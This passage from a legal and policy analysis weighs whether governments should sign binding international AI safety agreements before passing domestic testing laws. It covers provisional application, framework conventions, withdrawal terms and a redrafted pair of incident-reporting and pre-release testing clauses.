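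Different wording could change some of these answers. Suppose the agreement instead barred developers from releasing any frontier model that had not passed the tests in its annex, and the annex defined both the models and the passing scores. Because that rule is addressed to companies, courts in the EU and South Korea might apply it without a further law. American courts might too, if the Senate had approved the agreement as a treaty meant to take effect directly. British, Canadian and Australian courts would still need legislation before applying it.

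Even in the EU, nobody could fine a developer under the agreement unless a law provided for the fine. The European Court of Justice stressed in *Intertanko* that rules must define offences and their penalties clearly enough for people to know what will make them liable. A developer that released an untested model might therefore face a court order to withdraw it, but would probably not have to pay a penalty.

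## Signing now, signing with conditions, or waiting

A government with no AI testing law can usually still sign a binding agreement on testing, but it would then have promised its partners testing that it cannot require companies to do. It can accept that risk, limit its promises to what it can already deliver, or wait for its legislature to pass a testing law. The right choice depends mostly on whether a clause requires action from the government itself or from developers.

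### The case for signing early

The Call for Control said in September that industry, governments and society "must act now". On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a longer text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, because the models' development, use and effects cross borders. This is a good argument for sharing information. A Canadian testing law could control which models companies sell in Canada, but it would not give Canadian officials any news of an accident in a Californian laboratory.

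Early agreement can also make national rules compatible before governments have written them. The AI Act's threshold for the most capable models is already a tenth of California's, and aligning the two would now mean changing rules already in force. Testing has a similar problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that safety institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. That will be easier if they agree on how to run and record tests before their legislatures choose different methods.

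Advocates of early action also point out that legislatures are slow. Scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. In July the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can move fast when they want to, as when they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

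But treaties are slow too. The EU took almost four years to go from the Commission's first recommendation to ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told the July summit that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". The slowness of legislatures is therefore a better argument for small, quick arrangements between a few governments than for a global treaty.

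Some lawyers ask whether states already have a duty to act. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not delay measures against serious harm merely because the science is uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds fairly strong support for the principle in international law but says it is unclear whether the principle requires states to act on AI or only justifies action. A minister can therefore cite the principle as a reason to act early, but an adviser should not present it as requiring a signature, especially since a government could also take precautions through its own law.

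Signing early does not reliably lead to domestic rules either. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, and none acquired an obligation aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so. The convention covers AI systems in general, so this is weak evidence of what a treaty specifically on frontier models would achieve.

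### The case for waiting

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans. "You should do the same for your people," he added, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He was objecting to global governance in general rather than asking governments to sign later, but his argument puts national legislation first. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation at the same meeting.

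British ministers prefer the opposite order, with common international safeguards before a dedicated AI law. If the US government will accept only national rules while Britain waits for international ones, Britain may end up with neither.

A stronger reason to wait is that a government may be unable to keep its promise. In 2021 the United States joined an OECD agreement on a 15 percent minimum tax for large companies, but Congress never passed the legislation needed to carry it out. The EU adopted its own directive in 2022, and European governments had written the tax into their laws by the time President Trump withdrew American support when he returned to office in 2025. If the EU adopted a 30-day testing delay because the United States had promised one too, it could likewise end up with a rule that the United States doesn't follow.

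Signing early can also leave legislators with little to decide. The European Parliament could not amend the AI convention, and British MPs can object to a treaty but not rewrite it. If they dislike its definition of a frontier model, the government can change it only by reopening talks with every other party. Ministers can reduce this problem by publishing a draft and consulting a parliamentary committee before they sign. Doing so may reveal some of their negotiating position, but that seems worthwhile when the treaty would impose a duty on companies.

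Governments may also choose the wrong standard. A new technology is easy to control while its effects are still unclear and hard to control once they are known, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma. The most detailed draft treaty on AI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable over time.

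*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge favoured rules that adapt to new evidence rather than inaction. This is a fair reply to the argument for waiting if the treaty's numbers are easy to change, though somebody then has to control the changes.

Distrust is a separate objection. Semafor asked three senators about the AI talks the United States was preparing to hold with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared it would steal intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Waiting for an American testing law would not address Blumenthal's concern, because the law would not make China more trustworthy. Limiting what the two sides exchange would help more.

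National and international controls on nuclear power developed together, so their history does not settle which should come first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists domestic regulation first among four steps for governing AI, but it also reports that countries have developed their nuclear rules over about seventy years and that the International Atomic Energy Agency is 67 years old.

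The arguments for signing early are persuasive when the duties fall on governments, which can start sharing information now and stop if the arrangement fails. The arguments for waiting are better when the duties fall on companies, because the government may lose the vote needed to impose them. Many agreements contain both kinds of duty, and negotiators can treat them differently.

### Disclaimers and "subject to domestic law"

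The easiest way to sign early is to include a clause expressly denying legal effect, but partners may then not take the promise seriously. In February, Mint's opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* dismissed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration as language that countries can sign "without changing a thing". *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports the more hopeful view of the researchers Klein and Patrick that non-binding agreements could prepare the way for firmer ones. That seems more likely if the text sets a date for deciding whether to negotiate a binding version.

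Negotiators often add the words "subject to domestic law" to a binding agreement. A state normally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but this phrase writes the excuse into the treaty. If Britain promised, subject to domestic law, to make developers test their models, it would be promising almost nothing, since British law gives ministers no power to make them test, and its partners might not realise this. Britain could also weaken other promises later by changing its law. A better clause names the laws that limit the promise and specifies the date of the versions that apply.

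The Paris Declaration has a similar clause, which commits signatories to ensuring compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This requires very little in a country whose authorities have not chosen any standards, but it would require more once they had. Governments at different stages of legislation can therefore make the same commitment, provided nobody presents it as a common standard.

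### Delaying the duties or starting before ratification

A government can avoid promising too much by signing a treaty that enters into force only after the government has passed the necessary laws. The usual wording delays entry into force until each party has notified the others that its domestic procedures are complete. This means one parliament can delay the treaty for everyone. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force. An AI treaty could avoid this by taking effect between any two parties once both have passed their laws.

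Governments can begin joint work before a treaty takes effect. The signatories of the nuclear test ban treaty, which is still not in force, set up a preparatory commission that runs a worldwide network of stations for detecting explosions. AI institutes could likewise build a common testing programme while their legislatures debate whether to make testing compulsory.

Provisional application goes further by letting states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Signatories to the International Energy Agency's founding agreement applied it as soon as it was signed in November 1974, as far as their legislation allowed, and it entered into force in 1976. States could similarly apply an AI treaty's reporting duties from signature and its testing duties once the necessary laws were in place.

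The International Law Commission's guide to the provisional application of treaties stresses that provisional application is voluntary and that a country's internal law may limit it, but the agreement needs to state those limits. A state that consents in breach of its own rules on competence can invalidate that consent only under the same narrow exception that Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides for treaties.

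A government can owe large sums under a treaty it has signed but not ratified if the treaty applies provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 but never ratified it. The treaty applied provisionally to signatories unless this was inconsistent with their own laws. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Russia argued that its laws had not allowed it to apply the treaty's arbitration clause. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016, but a higher court reinstated them in 2020. An AI agreement should therefore list the articles that apply provisionally, and a government without a testing law should leave testing obligations off that list.

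Provisional application can also start before a legislature has had its say. In the EU, the Council can authorise it when it authorises signature, before the Parliament has consented to the agreement. In Britain, the 21-day procedure covers only ratification, so ministers could start applying a treaty before that procedure was complete. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, which reduces the risk for the government but does little to give its parliament a say.

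### Frameworks, protocols and declarations

If governments agree on the aim but not the details, they can sign a framework convention and add specific duties in later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on harmful emissions. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, once negotiators knew more about the problem. A government can consult its legislature again before it accepts each protocol.

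Governments might sign a framework agreement and then never agree on its protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews work by Villalobos and Maas, who recommend listing the planned protocols in the framework, with timetables for negotiating them, and specifying early how parties will check compliance. An AI framework could, for example, give governments a year to negotiate a protocol on incident reports and three years for one on testing. The EU would have to assess its competence again for each protocol.

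Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sketch a hypothetical, gradual path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration. In the second stage, they would open secure channels and tell each other in advance about major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before making a formal agreement. The communication channel that Trump and Xi announced in September resembles part of the second stage, although the two governments have not agreed to follow any such plan.

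A party can also use a declaration on implementation to clarify what it is promising, as the EU did for the AI convention, but its partners can later hold it to that declaration. A declaration that tries to exclude a duty is a reservation, whatever its title, and the treaty may prohibit reservations. In a two-party agreement, such a declaration is a proposal to change the text, so it needs the other side's acceptance.

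### Review and exit

A government that signs before its domestic law is ready needs a way to revise the agreement or leave it. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for a review conference every three years and lets a technical body change some definitions in between. The United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, would have a veto over the technical body. Amendments would take effect once the council agrees on them, so other parties could suggest changes but not block them.

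This would keep the treaty up to date, but Britain's Parliament might pass a law based on one training limit and then find that the US and China had agreed on a lower one. One compromise, used in shipping conventions, is that many technical changes take effect unless enough states object in time. An AI agreement could go further and exempt any party that objects within 90 days, but different limits might then apply in different countries.

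If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw without the other parties' consent. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention makes exceptions where the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies that right, but even then it requires at least 12 months' notice. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. A government whose parliament rejected its testing bill could hardly rely on Article 62, because the parties knew at signature that parliament might reject it.

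*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered how one party could leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests.

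Finke recommends that a limit on the computing power used to train AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. This reverses the order of the ozone convention, because the restrictions come first and governments decide later when to lift them. This approach would suit governments that think the danger is urgent, but would require domestic power over developers from the first day.

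Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require 12 months. The periods differ because the two proposals plan for different events during the notice period. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up, and notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. Scher and colleagues want time to remove or disable the departing country's large chip clusters, so that it cannot leave and immediately start a dangerous training run.

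An agreement only to share incident reports could use the shorter period, because ending it would not release a dangerous capability. But its confidentiality rules should still apply after a party leaves. Otherwise, a government might lose control of secrets it had already shared.

### A 72-hour clause and a 30-day clause

Suppose the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom draft a binding agreement with two operative clauses:

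1. The parties' AI bodies shall report serious AI incidents to each other within 72 hours.
2. The parties shall ensure that developers do not release a new frontier model until an AI body has had 30 days to test it.

The first clause is firmer than anything in the Paris Declaration, whose signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents but set no deadline. They agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Britain signed the declaration, but the United States and the EU did not.

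All three parties could probably promise some version of the first clause under existing powers, with the right approvals. The clause needs rewording because it does not specify when the 72 hours begin. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies have between two and fifteen days to send a first report, depending on the harm. If the clock started with the incident, the European AI Office could miss the deadline before it learned of the incident.

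The EU also has a confidentiality problem. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Neither the British institute nor the American testing centre is a regulator in the ordinary sense. Their governments could argue that the term should include any public body that does the same work, but the EU's lawyers should settle this before anyone signs. The parties could also name a British or American regulator as the recipient, though that regulator might know less about frontier models.

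In the United States, no federal law requires developers to report AI incidents to the testing centre. California's law requires them to report to a state office, usually within 15 days. The federal government could therefore promise to share the incidents it learns about, but it could not guarantee that it would learn about all of them. The Trade Secrets Act may also limit what the centre can send abroad.

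The British institute likewise depends on what companies choose to tell it. Its officials would have to check whether their arrangements with developers allow them to forward a report to Brussels or Washington. If the proposed limits on sharing in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill become law, the United States should be eligible to receive information because it belongs to Five Eyes, and the EU's member states because they belong to the European Economic Area. Ministers would need to confirm that the AI Office is also eligible, since it is part of an EU institution and not of a member state.

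The second clause is much harder because all three governments would need power over companies. The AI Act requires providers to test the most capable models and notify the Commission about them, and the Commission can restrict a model in some circumstances. But the Act does not require every new model to wait 30 days for a public body to test it, so the EU would have to amend the Act. The United States has only the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, and Britain has no general testing law. American and British officials could ask companies to wait, but could not guarantee that the companies would do so.

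### Redrafting both clauses

The following version separates what the parties can do now from what they can do only after legislation:

1. When the AI body that a party names in Annex A learns of a serious incident, the party shall notify the other parties within 72 hours. It may withhold details protected by a law listed in Annex B, but shall state that it has withheld them and identify the law.
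2. Each party shall ask developers in its jurisdiction to give its AI body access to every new frontier model 30 days before release.
3. Within 12 months, each party's executive shall propose to its legislature any law needed to make the 30-day wait compulsory.
4. A party must enforce the wait only after notifying the others that the necessary law is in force. Until all parties have done so, any party may withdraw on four months' notice.

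The deadline in the first clause now runs from when a named body learns of the incident. This excludes intelligence agencies from the duty, which makes the promise easier to keep but also weaker, because a party would not break it if its intelligence service knew about an incident and its AI body did not. The annex of laws protects each government from having to disclose company secrets, and the notice of withholding prevents a partner from mistaking legally required silence for good news. Annex B would have to include classification rules and an exception for the rare case in which even the notice would reveal a secret.

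The parties can comply with the second clause today because they don't need power over developers to ask. They would still need to define "frontier model", preferably in an annex that they can revise. If a company refused, the other governments would learn nothing from the agreement about how safe its model was.

The third clause requires a government only to propose legislation. A British minister can introduce a bill, the European Commission can propose legislation, and an American president can recommend a law to Congress. If the legislature rejects the proposal, the government has still complied. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter, requiring parties to pass or amend statutes where necessary to punish prohibited research. That gives other states more certainty, but a government could be in breach simply because its legislature rejected a bill.

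All three parties could therefore comply with the new text, but they might not sign it. The Trump administration would probably reject the third clause, since Kratsios has told other governments to leave American regulation to Americans. The parties could move the third and fourth clauses to a protocol that the EU and Britain would join first. Britain would then have to decide whether a compulsory wait was worth the risk of American companies withholding their models.

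### Signs that an arrangement has gone wrong

An adviser should worry if nobody can name the treaty article, statute or executive power that allows the government to promise each clause. A general reference to the importance of AI safety is not enough. If the government discovers after signing that a clause lacks a legal basis, it should tell its partners promptly, because carrying on in silence may look like confirmation of the commitment.

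Unclear wording is easier to test for. Before signing, each side can list three events that would break the agreement, and the two sides can then compare lists. Scott Bessent's two versions of the US-China understanding on military AI would produce different lists. The Paris Declaration also needs careful reading because its signatories "commit" to some things, "recognize" others and "acknowledge" still others. Citing it as a promise to share incident reports would overstate it.

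Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example for the details of a vulnerability or the telephone numbers of duty officers, but it is much harder to justify for the clauses on legal status, duties and withdrawal. If a government won't publish those clauses, the legislature cannot check what the government has promised, and later officials may not know that the promise exists. A government with a good reason to keep part of a text secret can usually publish the rest.

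The last sign is that nobody has planned how to carry out the agreement. Even the modest Australia-Canada memorandum sets deadlines for naming contact points and writing a workplan. A 72-hour reporting duty needs at least a named office, secure communications and someone on duty at weekends. The parties can easily test these arrangements by sending one another a mock incident report late on a Friday.
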